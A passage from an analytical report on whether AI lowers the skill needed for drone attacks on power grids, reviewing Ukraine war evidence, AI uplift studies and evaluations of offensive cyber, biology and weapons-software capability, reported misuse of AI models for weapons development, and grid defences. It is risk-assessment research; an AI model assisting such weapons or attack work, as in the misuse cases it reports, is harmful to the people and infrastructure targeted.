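Drones can attack power stations without AI because the stations don't move and their positions are on public maps. Russia's first Gerans had no AI and still helped to cause the power cuts of autumn 2022. Ukraine's heavy losses of generating capacity in spring 2024 came over a year before the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed-type drone with a camera and an AI module, which Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates to June 2025.

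Onboard AI could still help against a fixed site, mainly by keeping a drone on course. A Ukrainian air force official claimed in early 2026 that electronic interference stops nearly half of the Geran drones in some night attacks, according to CSIS. If better navigation saved all of those drones, about twice as many would stay in the air on such a night. Hits would probably rise by less, because air defences would shoot down some of the drones saved. Even a doubling would be well below the largest gains claimed for FPV drones.

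AI might also improve a drone's aim within a large site, but a person watching live video can do that too. In *Russia's new energy assault strategy pushes Ukraine into another winter of blackouts*, Blackburn describes an attack near Chernihiv in October 2025 that was much more precise than earlier ones. Blackburn links the better targeting to cameras on some of the drones and does not mention AI.

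A drone that navigates by itself is still vulnerable to gunfire and interceptors, and Ukraine's long-range attacks show how little navigation software can do against strong defences. About 10% of Ukraine's drones reach well-defended targets in Russia, according to officers interviewed by the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute (Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*). Comparing this rate with the 70–80% claimed at the front does not show AI's value, because the two rates measure different things.

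As onboard AI spread, several other changes occurred that could each explain increased damage to the grid. Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs Ukraine's Energy Research Centre, told Blackburn that Russia had roughly tripled the scale of its attacks in 2025 and begun to concentrate on one region at a time. Anokhin argues that the drones in large combined attacks mainly serve to exhaust air defences so that more missiles get through. Russia's jet-powered models are also harder to shoot down because of their speed, according to Meduza's *Why Russia's jet-powered Geran drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026).

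The war record alone cannot show that AI caused the damage to Ukraine's grid. Researchers would need to know which drones in a raid had AI software and what each of them hit. Examining wreckage could provide some of this information, but Ukraine is unlikely to publish the results during the war.

More recent claims are harder to judge. Frontliner says the Geran-4, introduced in 2026, can detect and strike targets on its own, while CSIS presents it mainly as a redesign for speed. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December. The newsletter also cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who believes Russia is using daytime raids on the city to test and adjust that guidance.

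Luzghin infers Russia's purpose from the pattern of the attacks and thinks intimidating residents is another motive. If he is right, AI may matter more to attacks on cities in 2027 than it has so far. Neither claim is evidence that the drones chose their own targets, because a drone can guide itself to a place a person picked before launch.

### Less piloting, more engineering

Onboard autonomy makes some of the operator's work easier. CSIS, relying partly on a Ukrainian military instructor, reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. Learning to fly an FPV drone by hand takes much longer. If average pilots with the software do outperform experts without it, an army can use far more people as drone pilots.

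The short training time covers only those functions. On most FPV drones, an operator still has to fly to the area and find the target before the software can follow it. Bondar reports that courses run by Project Archangel, a Russian volunteer network that has trained thousands of people, typically last two to three months. The courses also teach skills such as defending against enemy drones, so the comparison is not direct, but their length suggests that AI has not cut the training needed for drone warfare to a single day.

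AI replaces a pilot's skill at chasing moving targets, which matters least against a fixed target such as a power station. In the Nashville case, the plotter lacked a working explosive, which better guidance would not have provided.

Autonomy also creates new work for engineers. One Ukrainian company told CSIS that fitting its system to a new type of drone could take several weeks to a month. Developers have to keep updating recognition software as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. Even Ukraine, with a large drone industry and years of combat experience, was short of money, computing power and AI specialists in 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Andriy Chulyk, whose company makes drone guidance systems, told the Kyiv Independent that the company was not pursuing full autonomy. He said Tesla had worked on self-driving cars for ten years, with enormous resources,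 and still had no product that people could fully trust.

States are much better placed to do this work than small groups. Russia builds Geran drones at two sites with different design approaches, tries changes in combat and drops those that fail. According to CSIS, this cycle takes weeks. A state that launches thousands of drones a month can learn from failures that would end a small group's plans. A small group would also find it difficult to test in secret, because every flight could attract attention.

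Planning a mission also takes an organisation. The operator of a Ukrainian long-range drone told CSIS that he usually receives a 15- to 20-page plan for each mission, written by analysts he has never met. The software flies part of the route they planned.

The Molniya is the best example of a small team developing a drone that an army wants. Civilian engineers and volunteers first built it in garages, outside Russia's established arms industry. But unlike a clandestine group, they could work openly, have soldiers try their drones at the front, and rely on the state to pay for mass production.

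A small group might not need to do the engineering itself, because Ukrainian companies already sell target-following as a cheap add-on that other manufacturers can fit to their drones. The sellers encrypt their software to make it harder to copy, which slows its spread but may not stop it. Restricting parts is also difficult. Bondar found that more than half of the AI-related parts investigators recovered from Russian drones came from US-based companies, despite years of sanctions. Most were ordinary commercial electronics with many civilian uses, so controlling finished military guidance systems is probably more practical than controlling their parts.

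## Experiments on whether AI lowers the skill needed

A small group without engineers might use a general AI model to supply the skills it lacks. No public experiment has tested whether this would help anyone attack a power supply, and such an experiment would be hard to run ethically. Researchers have instead tested AI on harmless or simulated tasks in robotics, biology and computer security. In 2025, beginners got uneven and often small benefits from AI in these tests. By mid-2026, newer models could do some of the same tasks with almost no human help.

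### How an uplift study works

In an uplift study, researchers give the same task to two groups of similar people, one with an AI model and one without. They assign people to the groups at random so that differences in talent and experience tend to even out. The group without AI should still have ordinary resources such as search engines.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) express uplift as the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. If 20 of 100 people succeed without AI and 30 of 100 succeed with it, the ratio is 1.5. They also recommend testing the model alone. If it does as well as the people who use it, those people may only be passing on its answers.

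The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it can mislead when few people succeed without AI. A rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 30% to 90% both give a ratio of 3, but the first adds 2 successful people per hundred and the second adds 60.

Trials must also be very large when few participants succeed. If AI doubles the success rate from 30% to 60%, a trial needs about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance. If AI doubles the rate from 5% to 10%, the trial needs about 430 in each group. Beginners seldom succeed at difficult and dangerous tasks, so these tasks are the hardest to study.

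Most studies have been far smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of AI models on harmful tasks. Four give no sample size, and several of the others had 25 or fewer people in each group. Only one of the nine released its data.

The largest public trial of hands-on laboratory work was too small to show whether AI lowers the skill needed. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks without human guidance. Five of the 76 people who had only the internet finished the core tasks (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 who also had AI models (5.2%). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet-only group's ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than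 doubled it.

More detailed measurements suggested a modest benefit from AI. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and finished one task about six days earlier. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends using several measures of progress like these instead of a single yes-or-no test. However, both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

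Results can vary greatly with the choice of task. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners biology problems that they could solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of only about 1.4 for a typical laboratory task, although both studies used leading models from around mid-2025. The ratios are not directly comparable, because the first measures correct answers and the second measures completed procedures, but they suggest that AI helped people much more with questions about physical work than with the work itself.

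It is also becoming difficult to find a comparison group that doesn't use AI, since search engines now put AI answers above their results. Zhang and colleagues told their comparison group to avoid these answers. Four of the 76 people in Hong and colleagues' internet group admitted occasionally using AI tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this kind of contamination among the threats to a trial's validity. It makes the groups more alike, which can hide part of AI's effect. Participants' inexperience with AI can also hide part of the effect. Most people interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI safety tests, thought participants in such tests should have AI training or already know the tools.

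Researchers disagree about how much evidence to require. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a significance level of 0.005 for new claims instead of the usual 0.05, which reduces false alarms. Vaccaro and colleagues think missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm, so they keep the 0.05 level and want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect that would matter for safety. Either standard would require many more participants than most of these studies had.

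### Project Fetch

Among uplift studies with human participants, Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) is one of the closest to drone work, because participants had to write software to control a machine. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the experiment that August and published it in November. It randomly divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Each team had a day to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with a handheld controller, then with their own software, and finally without human steering.

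The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half the time. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. There were several ways to do this, and some of the information online was wrong. The team without Claude gave up on the easiest method too early, and the organisers eventually gave it a hint. Without the hint, the gap between the teams would probably have been wider. The team without Claude was faster at some other tasks, including writing a program to steer the robot, although its program was harder to use.

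The experiment compared only two teams, so the team with Claude would have had an even chance of finishing ahead even if Claude had made no difference. The participants also used Claude every day at work, and Anthropic acknowledges that losing it disoriented the team without it, which probably exaggerated its benefit.

The participants were also researchers and engineers at an AI company, so "non-expert" means someone who is good with computers but new to robots. The result is weak evidence about people who cannot program. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that Claude is useful, although it published the experiment's weaknesses along with the result.

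*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a second phase, published in June 2026, in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, worked alone except that a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. The model took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes and the team without it 361. When Anthropic tested its best model at the time alone, before the 2025 experiment, the model got stuck connecting to the robot.

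The new model moved the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but still could not control the ball precisely enough to bring it back. People using the handheld controller could do this after some practice, because they saw the ball drift and corrected their next move. A researcher with more robotics experience than the original participants programmed the robot to fetch the ball by itself, so human expertise still mattered for the hardest part.

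Phase two did not measure uplift, because no group of people used the newer model. It used a finished commercial robot, and Ilie and colleagues point out that none of the tasks involved the harder, low-level parts of robot control. They say more research is needed on whether models can design robotic systems.

Anthropic's *Project Pilot* found a similar mix of progress and failure with a small drone indoors. Its partner Andon Labs tested 15 models on five parts of a simple job, finding a person in an office and following them. It compared the models with software that people had written with AI help. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat this software on four parts in its best attempts, but on only three on average. When it had to do the whole job with a real drone, it could not get from room to room and flew into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

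Doing well on separate parts of a job doesn't guarantee completing the whole job. If each of five parts works 80% of the time and any failure ruins the job, the job succeeds only about a third of the time. Overall success can also rise suddenly as the parts improve. If each part worked 95% of the time, the job would succeed 77% of the time.

### RAND's cyber studies

Computer security provides the clearest evidence of how quickly results on AI uplift go out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND, a research organisation, to test whether AI helps less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. All of them worked on simulated attacks, and half could use leading AI models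 from 2025.

In most cases, AI made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a whole attack. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most from AI on the first questions. RAND interprets this as AI helping them get started, through some mixture of giving them basic knowledge and motivating them to continue.

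RAND published these results in May 2026, and a follow-up superseded them a month later. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to AI agents, which can run commands and act on the results instead of only answering questions. Using models available in April 2026, the agents solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20.

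| Task | People without AI | People with 2025 models | 2026 model working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four robot tasks (Project Fetch) | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Harder cyber challenges (RAND) | Almost nobody finished | Almost nobody finished | Under an hour each |

In both cases less than a year separated the models that people used from the ones that worked alone. A large human trial takes months to plan, run and publish, so its results usually describe models that newer ones have replaced. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using cheaper automated tests to predict uplift for new models, and running human trials only as spot checks or when a prediction is worrying. This would be faster, but the predictions could fail when the technology changes in kind, as it did from chatbots to agents between RAND's two studies.

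Despite its title, the follow-up used RAND's own researchers rather than novices. They gave the agents simple instructions that required no real knowledge of cybersecurity and stepped in when an agent got stuck, which a beginner could plausibly have done too. However, the systems the agents attacked had no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues say future tests should include people who can detect and respond to attacks, and note that AI may also be making defenders better.

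AI may not progress as quickly with drones as it has with hacking. An agent that makes a mistake on a computer can try again within seconds at almost no cost, while a failed flight can destroy the aircraft and take days to repeat.

### Anthropic's weapons evaluations

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) is more directly about weapons. Anthropic tested models on locating and identifying people from scattered information, and on writing software for simulated weapons, including drones. It concluded that models could do some of these tasks at a level previously limited to a small number of highly trained experts.

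Its clearest comparison with human experts is in locating outdoor photographs, not in weapons work. Anthropic's two best models at this task had median errors of 37 and 47 kilometres. In an earlier study, the best players of GeoGuessr, an online geography game, had a median error of 151 kilometres. The comparison is approximate because the players saw different images and could look around the scene. Even if the models are better than people at recognising places, that is weak evidence that they would be better at engineering.

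The stronger models produced working solutions to the weapons software tasks and improved them after each simulated test, while weaker models failed many of the tasks. On some of the hardest versions, every model failed. These differences show that the models are improving, but they do not show how a person using one would compare with an engineer.

Anthropic acknowledges that it tested the software only in simulation and did not directly measure how much the models help people. It expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important limit for now. But it regards the scores as a minimum, because the models had no internet access and no human partner. That is reasonable for the software itself, but real hardware would probably lower the scores, since parts break and behave in ways that a simulator leaves out.

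Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes six cases of actual misuse connected with conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four involved software for weapons, and the other two involved buying goods or gathering information. The users in the four software cases already had relevant expertise and access to the hardware. One group ran a live test, which appears to have failed.

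These cases show that people who work on weapons find AI useful enough to take risks to get it, but they can't be used to measure how much faster or better it made the work, because there is no comparison group that worked without AI. Anthropic also chose the cases for being notable, so they are not a representative sample of misuse.

### Developers' safeguards

AI developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run automatic filters called classifiers, and ban accounts that break their rules. After finding weapons-related misuse, Anthropic banned the accounts involved, added classifiers to detect and block requests about weapons development, and shared information with governments and other companies. It expects the classifiers to make mistakes, because much of the engineering involved also has civilian uses. Stricter filters would stop more misuse but also block some legitimate requests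 from students, hobbyists and drone companies.

Evidence on how well safeguards work is mixed. In RAND's first trial, half of the participants with AI had a request refused at least once, and the refusals slowed their work. But almost 90% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information. Both studies predate Anthropic's new weapons filters and concern other subjects, so they cannot show how well those filters work. Counting blocked requests would not show how much misuse Anthropic fails to notice.

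Safeguards also affect what an uplift study measures. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, so their trial estimated what the models could contribute if those classifiers failed. RAND's participants encountered refusals, so that trial came closer to measuring what an ordinary customer could get at the time.

A company can ban users from its service, but it cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it. Anthropic tested several openly released models and found them less capable than the best commercial ones but still capable enough to cause concern. It expects the gap to close eventually. If it does, safeguards on commercial services will mainly delay access to a given level of capability, and the delay will be useful only if governments and grid operators prepare during it.

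### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments tested whether AI helps someone cause a blackout. The programming skill that helped in Project Fetch may not be the skill an attacker lacks, since drones can reach a fixed site without onboard AI. The experiments also supplied things a real attacker would have to find.

Materials are the most obvious of these. Project Fetch provided a finished robot, and Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory. RAND's participants needed only computers. Anthropic has tested whether AI helps people draft plans for acquiring biological weapons. Vaccaro and colleagues report that scores were up to 2.5 times as high with AI, though the gain was not significant for every model. A better plan does not guarantee that someone can get the materials, and these tests did not concern explosives.

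Physical testing is another gap, but two individual accounts suggest that beginners struggle to turn AI advice into a working product. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (2026), an untrained reporter describes struggling for months despite a chatbot's help. MIT's *How novice coders can develop AI programs for military applications* (2026) follows Joshua Lynch, an Air Force cadet with no coding experience, who spent three months using chatbots to build battlefield software. Lynch spent most of that time learning the chatbots' limits and how to work around them, and ended up with a prototype that processed documents.

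Each account covers one person, who might have been unusually unlucky or inexperienced. MIT also notes that Lynch mostly used ordinary chat windows, whereas coding tools connected directly to a project are now standard. RAND's follow-up suggests these tools can make a large difference, at least for work done entirely on a computer.

The studies do not measure the risk of being caught either. Their participants had permission, so nobody would have called the police. AI could reduce this risk by letting one person do work that would otherwise need accomplices, any of whom might be an informant. It could also increase the risk, because a commercial service may keep records and report suspicious users. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

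Intent is even harder to study. Researchers can learn little from volunteers in an experiment about how many people want to damage a grid. The closest evidence is RAND's finding that AI motivated novices to continue, but those novices were completing an exercise that someone else had set, which is very different from starting a crime that could lead to life in prison.

Finally, grids can survive some damage, so completing a technical task would not necessarily cut off electricity. An experiment would have to account for this before its results could be used to estimate how many homes would lose power.

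### Whether skill was the main limit

The main argument that AI widens the pool of capable people is the speed of the change. In 2025, people often failed to get the best out of the models. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often scored higher than the beginners using them. An agent removes much of this problem, because the user no longer has to know which questions to ask or how to combine the answers. In RAND's first trial, novices also had larger estimated gains than technical participants, as one would expect if AI partly replaces skill.

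Research on cyberattacks supports this view. Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) argues that a shortage of experts has been the main limit on the strategic results of such attacks, and that AI will ease that shortage. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they coordinated the work rather than for their technical skill. The sample includes only people the company caught, and all of the misuse was in computing.

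If many people want to attack a grid but very few know how, even a small increase in the share who could do it would matter, so supporters of this view do not need to show that AI makes most beginners dangerous. Software also spreads easily, so one capable person could pass a working solution to many others.

The opposing case rests on past attacks, such as the arson in Berlin and the shooting in North Carolina. Neither method requires advanced engineering, yet such attacks are uncommon in countries at peace. If skill were the main obstacle, they should be much more frequent. It seems more likely that they are rare because few people want to carry them out, and many of those who do are afraid of being caught or give up.

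On this view, AI removes an obstacle that stopped few people. The weapons developers in Anthropic's cases already had expertise and hardware, and the Nashville plotter needed materials rather than programming. However, some people who wouldn't carry a rifle to a substation because they might be arrested might be willing to attack from a distance with a drone. If so, the number of shootings and fires is a poor guide to how many people would use drones if that became easier.

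The disagreement depends partly on whether the people who lack skill are the same people who lack materials. Suppose 1,000 people want to attack a grid with drones. Of these, 100 have the technical skill and 10 can get the materials. If skill and access to materials are unrelated, about one person has both, and AI that gave everyone the skill would raise that number to ten. But if the ten who can get the materials already have the skill, the number is already ten and AI would not raise it.

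These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Anthropic's weapons cases look more like the second situation, but they involve organised projects rather than isolated extremists. They suggest that AI currently helps groups more if they already have equipment and some engineers, because it can do part of the work of a larger team. The evidence that skill was the main limit is much weaker for a lone plotter, at least for an attack that would cut power for a few days. A longer campaign would require more skill, but also more money, equipment and people, which a model cannot supply.

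The modest results from 2025 are still a poor reason for confidence about 2027. A better test would have real beginners use today's AI agents to complete a harmless engineering project, including finding the parts and testing the result themselves. Comparing them with a group without AI would show how much of the recent progress in software carries over to physical work.

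## What protects a grid and speeds its repair

Most ways of protecting a grid work the same no matter who launches the drone or whether AI helped to build it. Ukraine has tried more of them than any other country. It shields transformers, shoots drones down, imports electricity and builds small power plants. Because it does all of this at once, it is hard to tell how much each measure contributes.

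### Shielding transformers

Shakhova reports that 235 Ukrainian transformers had a second level of physical protection by the end of October 2026. Energy minister Denys Shmyhal told parliament that a ballistic missile had hit only one piece of protected equipment in the previous six months. He said that at the current intensity of attack, restoring energy facilities would take months without this protection.

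Shmyhal's figure of one hit is hard to judge because he did not say how many protected transformers Russia had fired at. One hit in a hundred attempts would suggest much better protection than one in five. His claim also covers only ballistic missiles. Russia uses far more drones, and he did not say how many of them reached a protected site or what damage they did there.

There is no comparison group either. ForUA's *Російські атаки пошкодили понад 800 одиниць обладнання на енергооб’єктах* (2026) reports that about 350 of the more than 800 damaged pieces of equipment, or roughly 44%, were total losses. Shmyhal did not say how many of the 350 had protection. Even that number could mislead, because engineers presumably shielded the most important transformers first. Those transformers may also have had the best air defences nearby, which would make the shields look more effective than they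 are, or they may have attracted the heaviest attacks, which would make the shields look less effective.

Ukraine probably has the data for a fairer test of how much shields reduce damage. Welsch reports that work to protect critical infrastructure under Ukraine's regional plans was 46% complete in mid-April, so for months some sites had protection while similar ones did not yet. Officials could compare the two groups, but publishing the result would help Russia choose targets. Lenders keep paying for shields, which very likely reduce damage, but nobody outside the government can say by how much.

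Shields are also expensive. The Zaporizhzhia region spent almost 4 billion hryvnias (about $88 million) in 18 months on protecting critical infrastructure, according to *На Запоріжжі першими в Україні будують підземний захист трансформаторів* (Костенко, 2026). The same spending in each of Ukraine's 24 regions would total about $2.1 billion. That estimate is probably too high, since Zaporizhzhia is on the front line, but it is nearly four times the €500 million that Shmyhal wanted for restoring the energy system before winter. However, unlike a repair, which the next attack can undo, a shield can last for several winters.

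### Interception in 2026

Ukraine's reported interception rate for drones rose from 80.2% in December 2025 to 90% in March 2026 (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). *Ukraine claims near-90% air-defense success in March as attacks increase* (Ruitenberg, 2026) attributes the March figure to the Defence Ministry, which was reporting on its own forces. The ministry credited new air defence systems and improvements to older ones.

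Ukraine tried interceptor drones, which bring down other drones, in combat in 2025 and began using them at scale in 2026, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). The number of interceptor flights rose by nearly 55% between February and March, and by May interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types. An interceptor typically costs a few thousand dollars, less than a Shahed-type drone.

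Interceptors probably explain a good part of the improvement, because the rate rose as Ukraine used more of them. But other defences and the weather were also improving at the time. The total of 3,500 is also modest compared with the 6,583 long-range drones Russia launched in April alone.

The rate then fell from 90.1% in June to 86.8% in July, which Welsch attributes mainly to Russia's faster, jet-powered drones. Harasym and colleagues report that Russia launched around 350 of these in June and 1,500 in July.

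Even a fall of 3.3 percentage points can matter, because the damage depends on how many drones get through, which is the number launched multiplied by the share the defence misses. These are the results for 5,000 drones a month.

| Interception rate | Drones stopped | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 91.5% (May 2026) | 4,575 | 425 |
| 90.1% (June 2026) | 4,505 | 495 |
| 86.8% (July 2026) | 4,340 | 660 |
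| 80% | 4,000 | 1,000 |

Ukraine's interception rate fell between June and July, which lets a third more drones through. If Russia doubled its launches to 10,000, Ukraine would have to stop 95% to keep the number getting through at the June level. Ukrainian military intelligence thought Russia could build about 11,000 drones in August, including decoys.

The actual figures for May and July show the same effect. Russia launched 7,503 drones in May, and about 640 got through at Welsch's 91.5% interception rate. In July it launched 4,861, over a third fewer, and again about 640 got through. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is firing more missiles and drones than Ukraine can stop* reports that only January and April had seen more drones reach their targets that year, which conflicts with Welsch's figure of 671 for March. Welsch counted 515 targets hit in March and 595 in April, or 77% and 82% of the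 drones that got through. At those rates, the 660 drones in the table would hit roughly 510 to 540 targets, only some of them connected with electricity.

### What the autumn figures show

The share of drones destroyed looks much lower in October than in July, partly because the October figure leaves out decoys, which Welsch's monthly rates include. Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) reports 4,859 drones destroyed out of 6,473, or 75%. With decoys, the number destroyed that month was 7,143, according to Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). So the drop from 86.8% in July to 75% in October does not measure how much the defence weakened.

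Interception rates can differ widely between sources even for the same month. For July, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported more than 5,300 interceptions out of over 9,000 drones and missiles, about 59% (*Ukrainian air defence intercepted over 5,300 aerial targets during large-scale attacks*, 2026). Welsch counted 5,237 launches that month, fewer than the ministry's interceptions. The ministry may include drones used near the front line, most of which Welsch leaves out.

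In October, Ukraine stopped 66% of jet-powered drones and 89% of the older propeller-driven ones. Its overall rate was 75%, so about 60% of the drones must have been jet-powered. Russia's shift towards jet-powered drones therefore lowered the overall rate, even if Ukraine was getting better at stopping each type.

Improvement in the interception rate for jet-powered drones is less certain than official statements suggest. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) cites President Zelensky's figure that Ukraine stopped about 55% of 2,730 jet-powered drones in September, or roughly 1,500. But *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) lists 1,935 interceptions of jet-powered Shaheds, which would be 71% of the same total. October's 66% was a clear improvement if Zelensky's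 figure is right, but a slight decline if the ministry's is.

The evidence for November is more encouraging. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) counts 5,284 of 6,421 drones downed, or 82%. It also lists more missiles downed than launched, so it contains at least one error, but its drone figures are consistent with each other. Ukraine reported stopping 77% of jet-powered drones and 91% of others in the week of 22 to 28 November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). About 325 drones got through, 255 of them jet-powered.

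On 6 December the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said that Ukraine was stopping at least 80% of jet-powered drones and 95 to 100% of ordinary ones, depending on the weather. He called even the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation for us." F-16 fighters bring down 40% of the jet-powered drones, but using them costs much more than using interceptor drones, and Ukraine depends on allies for the aircraft and missiles.

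None of these rates measures how much electricity the defences saved. Fenbert also reports a United Nations finding that almost twice as many civilians died in October 2026 as in October 2025. Missiles caused some of those deaths, and a rate for drones does not cover missiles.

### Spare equipment and repair crews

Defences can't prevent all damage, so recovery depends on parts and people. A new large transformer can take years to arrive, which means a country under attack needs equipment that already exists. Ukraine receives much of this equipment as aid. The Mykolaiv region received 26 transformers and eight sets of substation equipment in July 2026, according to Delo.ua's *Миколаївщина отримала 26 силових трансформаторів для посилення енергостійкості області*. In August, companies in the Kharkiv and Zaporizhzhia regions received transformers for repairs, according to Delo.ua's *Енергетики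 двох прифронтових областей отримали обладнання для ремонтів*. In September, the country was waiting for 12 more through the UN Development Programme (Черненко, 2026, *Шмигаль зустрівся з адміністратором ПРООН*).

These deliveries are hard to compare with the 350 pieces of equipment that Ukraine lost outright in September and October. A "piece of equipment" can be a huge transformer or a switch, and transformers vary greatly in size, so the number of units delivered doesn't show how much of the lost supply they can restore.

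In peacetime, companies can save money by sharing spares. Suppose ten companies each have a 10% chance of losing one transformer in a given year. They need ten spares if each keeps its own, but three shared spares would be enough in almost 99% of years. This works only if the transformers are similar enough to swap and the losses are independent. A storm or a coordinated attack could damage several at once, so a pool meant for such events has to be larger than one for ordinary breakdowns. American utilities have had a transformer-sharing programme since 2006, set up with terrorism in mind.

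Repairing a grid depends on crews as much as parts. Russia damaged more than 800 pieces of equipment in about 60 days, or roughly 93 a week. Crews that could repair 100 a week would keep up, but if they could repair only 80, the backlog would grow by about 13 every week for as long as the attacks lasted. A fairly small difference in the number of crews can therefore determine whether the backlog keeps growing. Training people for high-voltage work takes years, so a government can't quickly clear a backlog by hiring.

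By early May 2026, Ukraine had restored about 4 of the 9 GW of generating capacity damaged the previous winter, according to Welsch. The easiest repairs usually come first, so the other 5 GW would probably have taken longer even without new attacks.

### Imports and smaller power plants

Imports can replace lost generation at once, as long as the lines are working and the neighbours have power to sell. Ukraine connected its grid to continental Europe's in March 2022. Since December 2024, European operators have allowed Ukraine and Moldova together to import at least 2.1 GW. That equals more than a sixth of the 12 GW of generating capacity Ukraine had left in summer 2026. But neighbouring countries have their own evening peaks in demand, often on the same cold days, and Ukrainian buyers must pay the market price.

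Ukraine is also building smaller plants in many places, an approach called distributed generation. Shakhova describes loans of about $20 million for four gas-engine projects that will add around 60 MW in western Ukraine, an average of about 15 MW each. Losing one would remove roughly 0.1% of Ukraine's remaining capacity, compared with 5% for a 600 MW plant.

Sixty megawatts is only 0.5% of Ukraine's remaining capacity. Replacing all 9 GW damaged in the winter of 2025–26 would take 600 plants of 15 MW each and, at the same price per megawatt, about $3 billion. The real price would probably be higher, because $330,000 per megawatt is low for gas engines and the loans may not cover every cost. The plants would also need sites, staff, grid connections and gas. The shutdown of the Khor Mor gas field in Iraq showed that many power plants can lose their fuel at the same time.

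Batteries help a grid at peak times and when a plant suddenly stops, but they have to charge first, so they cannot make up for a long shortage of generation. Ukraine had connected 600 MW of battery storage by early May and had issued technical specifications for another 1.4 GW.

Distributed generation is most useful for hospitals, water pumps and heating, which need much less power than a whole city. A local generator can keep them running while crews repair the grid. No published comparison shows how many hours of outage such generators have prevented in Ukraine, but the benefit to a water utility with its own working generator is fairly clear.

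### Who pays in Ukraine

Foreign governments and development banks finance a large part of this work.

| Purpose | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting Ukrenergo's substations | Up to €275 million, in preparation | European Investment Bank (EIB) |
| Four small gas-engine projects | About $20 million in loans | Finnish-Ukrainian Investment Fund |
| Energy equipment for Naftogaz, the state gas company | $300 million | International Monetary Fund, World Bank and US Export-Import Bank |
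| Energy, industry and social infrastructure | €233 million | German government |
| Energy, housing and infrastructure | Over €600 million | European Commission and EIB |

The substation project comes from 24 Канал's *Защита от отключений электроэнергии* (2026), and Welsch lists the last three packages. The sum of these amounts would include more than spending on the grid, because two of the packages also cover other things. Some of the money is loans, which Ukrainian taxpayers and electricity customers will eventually have to repay.

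In countries at peace, customers usually pay for grid protection through their bills, after a regulator has approved the spending. The regulator must judge whether protection against an attack that may never come is worth more than a new power line or a lower bill, and the companies asking for the money know more about the risks than the regulator does.

### Who may stop a drone

Defending a power station in peacetime is partly a legal problem, as the companies in GridEx VIII found. Before December 2025, only a few federal departments had clear authority to disable a drone in the United States, and only for certain sites and missions. The Safer Skies Act, which Congress passed as part of that year's defence bill, extended this authority to state and local police and prison agencies. Officers must first complete federal training and may use only approved equipment.

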